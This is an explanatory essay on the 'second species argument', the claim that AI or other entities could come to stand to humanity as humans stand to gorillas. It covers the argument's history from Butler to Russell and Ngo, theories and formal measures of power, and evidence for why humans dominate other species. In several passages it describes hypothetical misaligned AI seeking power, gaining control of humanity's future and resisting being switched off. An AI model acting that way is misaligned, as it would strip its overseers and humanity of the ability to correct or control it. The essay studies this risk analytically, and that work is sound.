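# Whether entities more powerful than humanity could exist, and what would make them a concern

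## The argument from human dominance over other species

Humans control the fate of most other large animals. According to the second species argument, if something else came to exceed humans in whatever gives them that control, humans would lose control of their own future, as other animals lost control of theirs. Most writers apply the argument to artificial intelligence (AI), but it also applies to anything else that might surpass humans, including visitors from another planet.

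The usual example is the gorilla. A gorilla is far stronger than a person, but whether gorillas survive now depends on how much forest people clear, whether they hunt, and whether they pay for national parks and guards. Gorillas have no part in these decisions. Most of the people who clear the forest want timber or farmland and don't wish gorillas any harm. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that the species has "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow." The worry is that something more powerful than humans could one day put them in the same position.

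### Agents, intelligence and superintelligence

In this argument, an agent is anything that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects, such as a person picking a route to work. AI researchers often use the word more broadly. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines an agent as any entity that perceives and acts, which includes robots, corporations, nations and even thermostats. The narrower sense excludes thermostats, which do not weigh one outcome against another, but can still include corporations and nations. An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal, for instance by planning an experiment, running it and correcting its own mistakes.

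Intelligence is the ability to find effective means to goals across many kinds of problem. Russell traces this idea to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and not about ends. AI researchers adopted it in the 1940s and 1950s, and came to consider a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions could be expected to achieve its objectives. The definition does not require an agent to have good goals or to be conscious, so it includes a skilled poisoner, as well as a machine that feels nothing but is good at achieving its objectives.

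The phrase "across many kinds of problem" matters because a machine's abilities can be much more uneven than a person's. Russell gives the example of a search engine, which has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and a chess program, for which the reverse is true. He concludes that there will be no single moment when AI overtakes human intelligence.

A superintelligence is therefore a mind or system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of thinking that matter in practice, not just at one game. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to popularise the term. Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, opened an interview with him using his working definition, which covers any intellect that far outperforms human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest." Both definitions concern only thinking. The argument has to show that a superintelligence would also be more powerful than humanity,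 and cannot make this part of the definition.

### From Butler to Russell

Speculation of this kind is older than the electronic computer. Russell found what may be the first case in an 1847 religious journal. Its editor, Richard Thornton, wondered whether calculating machines might learn to fix their own defects and then produce ideas beyond human understanding, but hardly anyone noticed.

Samuel Butler made the comparison with animals in 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, sent a letter to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, described machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than animals or plants. Butler argued that usefulness to humans shaped machines as natural selection shaped living things. He thought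 humans were building their own successors "in the supremacy of the earth" by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that this power would one day serve machines as intellect had served people. He predicted that humans would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly. He wrote that people on the whole treat their horses and dogs kindly, and that the machines would have a further reason to be kind, since they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. He thought humans would probably be better off under the machines than they were in 1863. He nevertheless ended by calling for immediate war to the death against every machine of every sort, adding that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. His position suggests that someone can object to losing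 control even while expecting to be well looked after.

It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this. He returned to the theme in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), set in a country that has banned machinery after a civil war over it, and Russell reads him as ambivalent there.

Alan Turing, a mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, cited Butler's story. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, which Russell quotes, he said that once machines could think at all, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, but he did not explain how better thinking would turn into control. In a BBC radio talk the same year, he considered keeping machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments. Even if that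 worked, he said, humans would feel greatly humbled as a species.

In a 1965 paper, I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Bostrom (2014) includes this condition when he reprints the passage in *Superintelligence*, but Russell remarks that writers who quote Good usually leave it out. Yet Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine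 early.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the comparison with gorillas to a wide readership. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of the book, humans owe their dominant position to abilities that other animals' brains lack. If machines came to surpass humans in general intelligence, the fate of humans would depend on the machines, as the fate of gorillas now depends on humans. The summary adds that humans have one advantage, since they get to make the first move. The gorilla's ancestors had no such chance, because although they produced the lineage that led to humans, around ten million years ago, they did so by accident.

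Russell named this comparison the "gorilla problem", which he defines as whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that contains machines of substantially greater intelligence. He treats it as a problem to solve and distrusts the queasy feeling that usually comes with it. He argues that if people had only that unease to go on, the only plausible response would be to try to ban work on human-level, general-purpose AI. He dislikes the idea of a ban and thinks it unworkable, and would rather find out exactly why making better AI might be a bad thing.

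He has since shortened the argument further: intelligence gives humans power over the world and other species, and humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so humans face the problem of keeping power over things far more powerful than themselves. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023), Russell described his research of the past decade as an attempt to learn how people can "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us".

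### The second species argument

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo named the "second species argument" in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can. Ngo writes that human intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and so control the world more than any other species does. He argues that AI systems will eventually become better than people at the tasks that let people keep that control. If those systems do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

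Ngo thought this version too vague to assess, so he broke it into four premises. Without a concerted effort to prevent it, he argued, there is a significant chance that all of the following will come true:

- People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
- Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
- Their goals will be misaligned with human goals, which means that the AIs will aim at outcomes people would not want, at the expense of outcomes they would.
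- The development of such AIs will lead to the AIs gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo concludes by giving reasons for the premises. Many training environments reward a system for pursuing goals, and some of those goals will grow in scope when the system applies them to new situations. Human desires are complicated, and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. AIs would then have a route to control through superhuman intelligence, technology and coordination. How far they got would depend on how fast AI developed, how well people could see what the systems were doing, how they were restricted when deployed, and how well humans cooperated politically and economically.

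Ngo also ranks the premises by how sure he is of each, taking the earlier ones as given. He is most confident that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, then that such AIs would gain control if they were misaligned agents, and then that their goals would be misaligned. He is least confident that they would be agents with large-scale goals. He concedes that his arguments about goals may rely too heavily on treating AIs as if they were people. But he sees no easy way to avoid discussing motives, because humans owe their success to a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as to intelligence.

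In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) starts from the premise that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and concludes, "That's scary." He acknowledges that this is "very far from airtight logic" but values it as an intuition pump, a quick way to make a worry vivid. He uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk from AI. With a little more time, he adds that if superintelligent AIs ended up pursuing goals that conflict with human interests, people would be unable to stop them.

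That extra sentence begins with an "if" and leaves open whether the conflict will arise. Ngo, by contrast, uses two of his four premises to argue that it might well. Carlsmith also regrets that talk of rival species leaves so much out. A new kind of mind might be a competitor, but it might also be a fellow creature, and he wishes people could meet it with more curiosity and less fear.

The argument can also be made without any premise about the AI's goals. *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), by the research group AI Impacts, is one such version ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). It starts from the observation that when humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get it, because they are more cognitively capable. From this it infers that if a cognitively superior "species" appears, people will no longer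 control what happens, and the future will be worth far less than it could have been. Its other premise is that AI will be that species. This version assumes that the loss of value follows directly from the loss of control.

### The argument in steps

The versions differ in what they assume and in how much they try to prove. Four steps capture what they share, with the disputed parts kept separate:

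1. Human control over other species rests on certain advantages.
2. Something could exceed humanity in those advantages.
3. It would then be more powerful than humanity.
4. It would use that power against human interests.

If all four hold for some entity, and that entity comes to exist, humans would stand to it roughly as gorillas stand to humans.

The first step uses the phrase "certain advantages", where Bostrom and Russell write of intelligence or cleverer brains, because people who accept that humans dominate other species still disagree about what caused it. The cause determines what the second step has to show. If individual brainpower explains human dominance, a single very clever machine might be enough. But if dominance came from large numbers of people pooling what they know, a new entity would have to outdo humanity at pooling knowledge.

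The second step is only that entities more powerful than humanity could exist, so one can accept it and still believe that none will exist for centuries. Ngo's first premise is stronger, since he thinks there is a significant chance that people will build one.

The third step is a comparison with humanity as a whole, including its armies and industries, rather than with one unaided person. Turing's "therefore" belongs to this step, as does Ngo's claim that misaligned AIs would gain control. AI Impacts quotes Bostrom's 2015 defence of a similar step. He said that chimpanzees had reasons to flick humanity's off switch, and that humans do have one, at the throat. In his view, the chimpanzees never managed it because humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligence would be much better at that.

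The fourth step does not require malice. People who clear a forest act against the interests of the gorillas in it even if they never think about the gorillas. Ngo's two premises about goals belong to this step, and Butler comes closest to denying it. The first three steps alone still support a weaker conclusion, that the future of humanity would depend on the choices of something else, which was reason enough for Butler to want the machines destroyed.

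Set out this way, the argument is more than an analogy, because the gorilla is evidence for a general claim about what gives one group control over another. A difference between gorillas and humans counts against the argument only if it breaks one of the steps. Carlsmith mentions such a difference when he discusses the comparison with aliens on their way to Earth, noting that with AI "we get to build the aliens in question". This mainly affects the fourth step, because the builders of a mind may be able to influence what it wants.

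The more powerful entities could be AI systems or extraterrestrials. Russell asks people to imagine a message from a superior alien civilisation announcing that it will arrive in thirty to fifty years. Ngo uses the example to argue that people could doubt both that the message was genuine and that the aliens were hostile, and still agree that humanity should put great effort into preparing.

Humans enhanced through changes to their biology or by merging with machines are a third possibility. In a passage quoted by AI Impacts, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that a merger of humans and AI is probably the best case, because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. States and companies also belong on the list. They can pursue goals and already do things no individual could, but they consist of people, so they are a useful test of what "more powerful than humanity"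 means.

Of the candidates, AI gets the most attention in 2026 because some of the world's richest companies are spending enormous sums to build it, and their systems already match or beat experts at a growing range of intellectual work. Nobody knows whether aliens exist within reach of Earth, and human enhancement has moved much more slowly than AI. Russell also favors concentrating on AI because people still have some say over how it turns out.

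## What it means to be more powerful than humanity

The third step of the second species argument compares a new entity's power with humanity's. This comparison is difficult because "power" can mean the ability to do something, such as a pilot's power to cross an ocean, or control over others, such as a general's power over soldiers. An argument that switches from one meaning to the other can look sound when it isn't.

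### Power-to and power-over

Power-to is the capacity to bring about a wide range of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces this idea to Thomas Hobbes, who defined a person's power as the present means to some future good. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin pointed out that the word "power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean "to be able". Peter Morriss's book-length analysis of power treats it as a disposition, which something can have without ever using it, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. By this standard, an entity that could take control of the world but never chose to would still be powerful.

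Power-over is the capacity to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the standard version of this definition in *The Concept of Power* (1957). He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. The drivers all do so, but Dahl has no power over them because they would have done so anyway. A policeman at a junction does have power over the drivers if he sends the traffic left when most of it would have gone straight on.

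Dahl measured power as a difference in probability. Suppose the probability that a student called Jones will read a certain book over the holidays is 0.01, but rises to 0.99 if Dahl threatens to fail him. Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading is the difference, 0.98. If the threat didn't change the probability, his power would be zero.

Dahl also thought that the statement "A has power over B" was close to useless on its own. A full statement would give the resources A can draw on, how A uses them, which of B's actions they affect, and by how much. Without these details, people often can't say who has more power. Dahl could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left for New York. The New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He saw no way to say which was more powerful,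 because no single scale combines the number of people affected, what they do, and how much their behaviour changes.

Theorists disagree about how the two kinds of power are related. Amy Allen and Steven Lukes treat power-over, the capacity to impose one's will on other people, as one form of power-to. Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg consider them separate ideas that no single theory should combine. The second species argument can work with either view, as long as it is clear which kind of power each claim is about.

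### When one side's gain is another's loss

Writers who worry about AI seeking power usually mean power-to. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) defines power roughly as anything that would help many different agents reach many different goals in their environment. Money and computing power are examples. What counts as power depends on the environment, so gold would give little power to someone stranded alone on an island.

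One could argue that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain a great deal of it. This argument depends on the premise that whenever one party gains power, another loses it.

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, shows that this argument is invalid because the meaning of "power" changes between its premises. The first premise is true of domination, his term for illegitimate power-over, since nobody can dominate unless somebody else is dominated. But the second premise is about power-to. People expect AI systems to seek power because resources such as money and technology are useful for almost any goal, and one party can gain power-to without taking anything from anyone else. In Bales's example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients, who are now healthy.

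Even power-over does not always take power away from the other person. Bales borrows Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and who plays where. The players have agreed to this, and it makes them better at basketball, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them.

Humans could still lose their power, but the argument needs another premise to show that they would, and Bales offers two ways to supply one. An AI system that has power-to might use it to gain power over people, either because their work was useful to it or because they might otherwise switch it off. Or it might leave people with less power-to, by taking things they need or by changing the world around them. Some gains don't leave others with less, as when a new mining technique gives everyone more metal. But theft leaves the owner with less, and taking good farmland leaves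 less for others because the supply is limited. Bales also distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment (domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement), which can occur separately.

How much power one party has can depend heavily on what the others want. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), defines power as the ability to influence how likely different outcomes are. He imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any one of them suggested something else, the others would go along with it. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza, since each could bring about any order with certainty. If the friends wanted different toppings and stopped giving way, they couldn't all have this power, because one could be sure of getting anchovies only if the others were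 unable to prevent it.

### A measure of power-to

The best-known attempt to measure power-to comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It measures this by averaging how well an agent in a given position could do at each of many possible goals, and calls the result POWER, in capitals, to distinguish it from the everyday word.

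A simple example is a building with four places: an entrance, a cell, a hall and a side room. An agent starts in the entrance and must go left into the cell, which it can never leave, or right into the hall. In the hall, it can stay or move to the side room and stay there. A goal gives each place a score between 0 and 1, and at every step the agent collects the score of the place it is in. Nobody knows the agent's goal, so each score is drawn at random, with all values equally likely.

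In the cell, the agent gets the cell's score at every step. A random number between 0 and 1 is 1/2 on average, so the cell has a POWER of 1/2. In the hall, the agent can pick whichever of two places has the higher score. The higher of two random numbers is 2/3 on average, so the hall has a POWER of 2/3. With three places, this would rise to 3/4, and with nine, to 9/10. Each extra option raises POWER, but by less than the one before.

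The full definition also covers agents that care less about later rewards than about earlier ones:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over all goals, of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current position, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later scores. V(s) is the highest total score, weighted this way, that the agent could collect from s onwards. R(s) is the score of s itself, which Turner and colleagues subtract because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step. In both examples γ cancels out, leaving 1/2 for the cell and 2/3 for the hall.

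POWER is an average over goals, so an agent with a particular goal may prefer a position with less POWER. If the cell scores 0.9, the hall 0.2 and the side room 0.6, the agent does better in the cell. POWER also depends on which goals are averaged. If the only possible goal were to sit in the cell, the cell would have a POWER of 1 and the hall a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues reply that for every set of goals that gives the cell more POWER, swapping the scores of the cell and the hall produces a set that gives the hall more. The cell therefore can't have more POWER than the hall under most sets of goals. This argument treats every such swap as equally likely, but they acknowledge that designers try to choose good goals rather than picking them at random.

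Tarsney found a deeper limit, which his proof illustrates with three possible outcomes. Someone in the first position can rule out one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. Someone in the second position can raise the chance of one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. A person who dreads one outcome and is happy with either of the others should choose the first position, because the second would leave a 1/5 chance of the dreaded outcome. But a person who wants only one of the outcomes should choose the second position, which raises the chance of getting it from 1/2 to 3/5.

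Neither position is simply more powerful. This problem is general, since Tarsney proved that no ranking of all possible positions can reliably predict which one an agent will prefer if nothing is known about its goals. But the ability to bring about any outcome is at least as good as any other position, whatever the agent wants. It may therefore be easier to recognise an entity with nearly total power than to rank two entities that are strong in different ways.

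### What changes when there are opponents

The basic version of POWER leaves out the agent's abilities and the actions of other agents, both of which matter a great deal here. It assumes that the agent always makes the best possible choice, so a genius and a fool in the same position have the same POWER. It also treats everything else in the environment as passive, so nobody can act to block the agent's options. Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power from others.

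Suppose a second agent holds the key to the side room. If it leaves the door open, the hall still has a POWER of 2/3. If it keeps the door locked while the first agent is in the hall, the hall's POWER drops to 1/2, the same as the cell's. If the second agent knows the first agent's goal and always forces the first agent into whichever of the two places scores lower, the hall's POWER drops to 1/3, the average of the lower of two random numbers. This is half the original figure, although the hall itself has not changed.

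Jacob Stavrianos extended the measure to cases like this in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, part of a project that Turner supervised. The extended version measures the best that one player could do if the behaviour of all the other players stayed fixed. Oddly, this means that two beginners playing chess against each other both have the power to win, because perfect play by either would easily beat what the other is actually going to do.

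Stavrianos then looked at games in which one player's gain is always another's loss. He proved that the players' POWER adds up to more than the total payoff available, unless each player is making the best possible reply to the others. The surplus comes from mistakes that other players could exploit. As the players improve, the mistakes disappear, and one player can then gain power only if another loses it. Humans and AI systems need not be in such a game, since they could want some of the same things. Stavrianos had only begun to study cases between full conflict and full agreement. *Summary of the sequence* describes later experiments in which several learning agents with unrelated goals, placed together, tended to compete unless the researchers worked to align their goals.

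One can also use this kind of measure to protect people. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a way to calculate how much power humans have over the long term, and cautiously suggests that AI systems might be safer if their objective were to increase that power.

The chess beginners raise the question of whether to compare an entity with humanity as it usually behaves or with humanity at its best. People often respond badly to threats, so an entity might get its way in the first case but lose in the second. In a comment on Stavrianos's article, Turner says he first thought of measuring an agent's power by assuming that everyone else would do their utmost to thwart it. He decided that this wasn't quite right as a general measure, but it works well as a strict test of whether an entity is more powerful than humanity.

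### A working definition

The phrase "more powerful than humanity" needs the kind of detail that Dahl wanted. Whether it applies to an entity depends on which outcomes the entity can control, who opposes it, how much warning they have, and how long its control lasts. A person with a doomsday bomb could decide whether humanity survives, but couldn't use the bomb to govern a country for long or to cure a disease. Beating one person is much easier than beating a state, and beating a state is easier than beating everyone at once. People with ten years to prepare can do things that people with ten minutes can't. A group that seizes a capital for an afternoon has much less power than one that can hold it for a century.

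As a working definition, an entity is more powerful than humanity if it could settle important outcomes against humanity's concerted opposition. Important outcomes include who lives, who controls land and energy, and who makes the rules. The definition says "could" because an entity can have power without using it, as Morriss would insist. Humanity is assumed to have all its tools, including any AI systems that still obey it. The definition resembles that of the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone could carry out their will "despite resistance".

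Humans are more powerful than gorillas. Even if all gorillas joined forces to defend their forest, people with guns and bulldozers could still clear it. Humans don't have the same power over rats, which survive in cities where people have spent centuries trying to get rid of them.

The definition should apply only to agents. A large enough asteroid could kill everyone, and with a week's warning nobody could stop it. With decades of warning, people might be able to push it off course, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. But even an asteroid that nobody could stop would not be powerful in the relevant sense, because it can't choose between outcomes or change its path to get around what people try. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction between passive damage and active opposition, noting that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't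 trying to stay where it is.

Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century alone, but something can do terrible harm for generations without being more powerful than humanity. Smallpox is a harder case than the asteroid because it spreads and evolves, and Carlsmith allows that pathogens are a closer analogy to a hostile agent than contamination is. But a virus makes no plans, and people eradicated smallpox once they made a concerted effort. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796, but for most of the time until 1967, when the World Health Organization began its intensified eradication campaign, people had an effective vaccine and did not coordinate its use. The last natural case came ten years after the campaign began.

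Being better than humans at a task is not the same as having power over them. A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers faster than almost anyone alive, but it has no goals and no way to act on the world, and anyone can take out its battery.

A caged gorilla can decide whether a keeper who climbs into its cage lives or dies, but it has little power over the zoo, because other people built the cage, hold the key and own a tranquilliser gun. Opening the cage door would make the gorilla more powerful without making it stronger or cleverer.

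Dahl took it for granted that Stalin was more powerful than Franklin Roosevelt in a great many ways, and then asked what exactly this meant. A dictator can have almost anyone in the country killed, and may defeat every opponent who actually appears. But dictators need soldiers, police and clerks to carry out their orders. If all of humanity acted together against a dictator, those people would be part of the opposition and the dictator would be alone. By this definition, no human dictator has ever been more powerful than humanity. This argument would not apply to a dictator whose army and police were machines that never refused an order.

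The example of the dictator also shows a weakness in the definition. Humanity almost never acts together, and dictators have stayed in power for decades because their opponents could not organise. An entity could likewise stay in power over all of humanity without meeting the definition, by keeping people divided or by making itself too useful to give up. An entity meets the definition only if even perfect cooperation could not stop it, and people could lose control well before that point. The same problem applies to states and companies, which also act through people who could in principle refuse.

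### Why intelligence is not the same as power

Intelligence is skill at finding means to goals, but power-to also requires having those means. A prisoner may work out a perfect escape plan but be unable to carry it out because he lacks the rope it requires. A person with little intelligence can also have a lot of power-to, for example by inheriting an army.

Carlsmith defines intelligence separately from power. When he calls a system more intelligent than humans, he means that it is better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He explicitly excludes being better at achieving its objectives, which would come close to being more powerful. He also notes that chimpanzees are far cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice, so the cleverer species does not always end up in charge.

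In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, the writer Mike Brock (2026) objects to podcast guests who ask listeners to imagine being an animal at the mercy of humans before anyone has explained what intelligence is. In his view, the gorilla comparison gives "a picture of helplessness" but doesn't show which capacities would put people in the same position with respect to a machine. He thinks the popular version of the argument moves from a system being better at a task to being smarter in general, and then to being able to pursue a future of its own choosing, as if these were all the same claim.

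Brock accepts that serious definitions of intelligence exist, but points out that they measure different things. Bostrom's working definition is roughly skill at reasoning about means and ends. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, because a system can do well on a familiar task just through a lot of practice. Brock argues that even if a machine scored high on any such measure, someone would still have to explain how its accomplishments would give it power over people who may oppose it.

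Brock is right about the short version of the argument, which goes straight from "smarter" to "in charge", but the longer versions do better. In a report published five years before Brock's essay, Carlsmith avoids relying on the word "intelligence". He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world: scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. This list directly answers the question of which capacities matter, although Carlsmith adds that it could change with technology and society.

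An AI system needs resources as well as skill to be powerful. One that excels at military strategy still needs something to fight with, and a brilliant hacker still needs access to a computer. Carlsmith also leaves open whether intelligence explains human power over other species. He writes that people can reasonably doubt that it is the best explanation, even when intelligence is taken to include the culture and technology that humans have accumulated.

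## Why humans dominate other species

The first step of the second species argument leaves open which advantages gave humans control over other species. The main candidates are greater individual intelligence, skill at learning from other people, knowledge that builds up over generations, and cooperation in large groups.

### How far human control extends

By weight, nearly all the world's mammals are now humans or animals that humans keep. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that humans contain 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, livestock 0.1 billion and all wild mammals together only 0.007 billion. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) uses living weight instead of carbon. It puts livestock at about 630 million tonnes, humans at 390 million, wild marine mammals at 40 million and wild land mammals at only about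 20 million. All the world's dogs weigh about as much as its wild land mammals, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025).

Most of this change is recent. Greenspoon and colleagues estimate in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) that wild mammals still weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the weight of wild mammals has more than halved. Figures for the time before humans spread across the world are much less certain. Bar-On and colleagues estimated that the weight of wild land mammals has fallen about sevenfold since then, but warned that such early values are very hard to estimate. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*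 criticizes journalists and campaigners for largely ignoring this warning.

The figures are evidence of human power because people caused the change and no other mammal could stop them. Total weight alone does not measure power. Termites together weigh about as much as humans, and bacteria weigh over a thousand times more. Cattle outweigh people, but people decide how many cattle there are, where they live and when they die.

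### The disappearance of the largest animals

Large animals began to die out long before anyone had farms or metal tools. Our World in Data counts more than 178 species of large mammal that went extinct between about 52,000 and 9,000 BCE. The biggest animals fared worst. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating land mammal weighing a tonne or more survived. The losses included giant ground sloths, mammoths and a giant marsupial.

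Most of the extinctions in Australia and New Guinea happened between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. Those in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. Madagascar lost its largest animals about 1,000 years ago, and New Zealand lost its largest about 600 years ago. Svenning and colleagues argue that the losses consistently followed people arriving in an area or settling it more intensively.

Other researchers blame the climate, which changed sharply during and after the last ice age. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (Stewart, Peters and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 360 papers and found that 82 named humans as the main cause, 82 named climate, 71 named both, and about a third gave no main cause. The split partly follows academic discipline and geography. In ecology journals, 36% of papers named humans and 17% named climate, while in journals of Quaternary science,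 the study of the past 2.6 million years, 31% named climate and 15% named humans. Climate is the most popular explanation for Eurasia and the Arctic, but almost every study of islands blames people.

A count of papers shows how divided researchers are, but not which side is right. The case that humans caused the extinctions seems stronger overall. Svenning and colleagues point out that the same kinds of animal had survived many earlier ice ages, some of them more severe. Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe continuously for 18 million years before they disappeared. Earlier changes in climate also killed plants and molluscs, whereas this wave of extinctions mostly spared small species. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman et al., 2023) used the genomes of 139 surviving large species to reconstruct how their numbers had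 changed. It found declines in 91% of them, and human expansion explained the pattern better than climate did. Climate may still have weakened particular populations, especially in the far north.

If people did cause most of these losses, they did it with spears and fire when the human population was still very small, and probably without intending to. Hunters who kill a slow-breeding animal slightly faster than it reproduces may not notice the decline within their lifetimes. The extinctions are therefore better evidence that humans greatly affected other species than that they deliberately controlled them. Deliberate control is easier to see in farming and modern conservation.

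### Comparing children with apes

If humans dominate because their brains are better at everything, even young children should outperform apes on every kind of task. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this prediction by giving the same set of tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia, and most were several years older than the children. The children had not started school, but had been using language for about a year.

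Ten of the sixteen tasks were about the physical world. They included keeping track of a hidden reward, telling which of two amounts was larger, and using a stick to pull in something out of reach. The other six were about other minds, and included copying a demonstrated solution to a problem and working out what an experimenter was trying and failing to do.

On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees got about 68% right, and the orangutans about 59%. The chimpanzees did better than the children at adding quantities and using the stick. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and both ape species only 33% to 36%. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans start out with a special talent for learning from others, which helps them acquire their other abilities. They call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

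The experiment is strong evidence against a uniform human advantage at that age. It is weaker evidence about adults, because children's brains keep developing for many years, and some of the later gap could come from that development rather than from culture. The social tasks may also have favoured the children, because the experimenter was human and the apes had to read another species' gestures, although these apes had grown up in close contact with people.

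In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) looked at whether groups could build on a solution once someone had found it. They made a puzzle box that opened in three stages. Sliding a door released a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. Chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys got carrot, then apple, then grapes. Children aged three and four got larger and more attractive stickers at each stage.

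Four groups of chimpanzees had the box for 30 hours each. Only one of the 33 animals reached the third stage, and four more reached the second. Adding trained chimpanzees to other groups as demonstrators made little difference. After 53 hours, no capuchin had reached the third stage and only two had reached the second. The children had two and a half hours, but 15 of the 35 reached the third stage.

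The children also helped one another. Dean and colleagues recorded 23 cases of a child teaching another, for example by saying which button to push, and 215 cases of a child giving away a sticker, but saw no monkey or chimpanzee teach in this way or voluntarily hand over food. Every child who reached the third stage had been taught, had received a gift or had mostly copied what others did. Seven of the eight children who never got past the start had none of this help. The results did not support several rival explanations, such as dominant animals keeping the others away from the box or thieves discouraging the animals that solved it.

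These results show that help and success went together, but not that the children needed help. In a follow-up co-written by Dean, *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, some children who were given the box on their own reached the final stage. The original experiment therefore could not show knowledge building up beyond what an individual could invent. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner doubted whether the children would have been as generous with sweets as with stickers. She agreed that humans are much better at this kind of learning, but thought the data could not rule it out in chimpanzees.

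### Knowledge that builds up over generations

Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. Nobody could work out alone how to make a smartphone, or even good Arctic clothing. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that this accumulation, rather than individual cleverness, explains why humans have done so well.

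Some of his best evidence comes from explorers who were stranded in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers later gathered and ground nardoo themselves, but seem to have missed the steps that make it safe. Nardoo can destroy vitamin B1 in the body if it isn't prepared properly. Burke and Wills died, while King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

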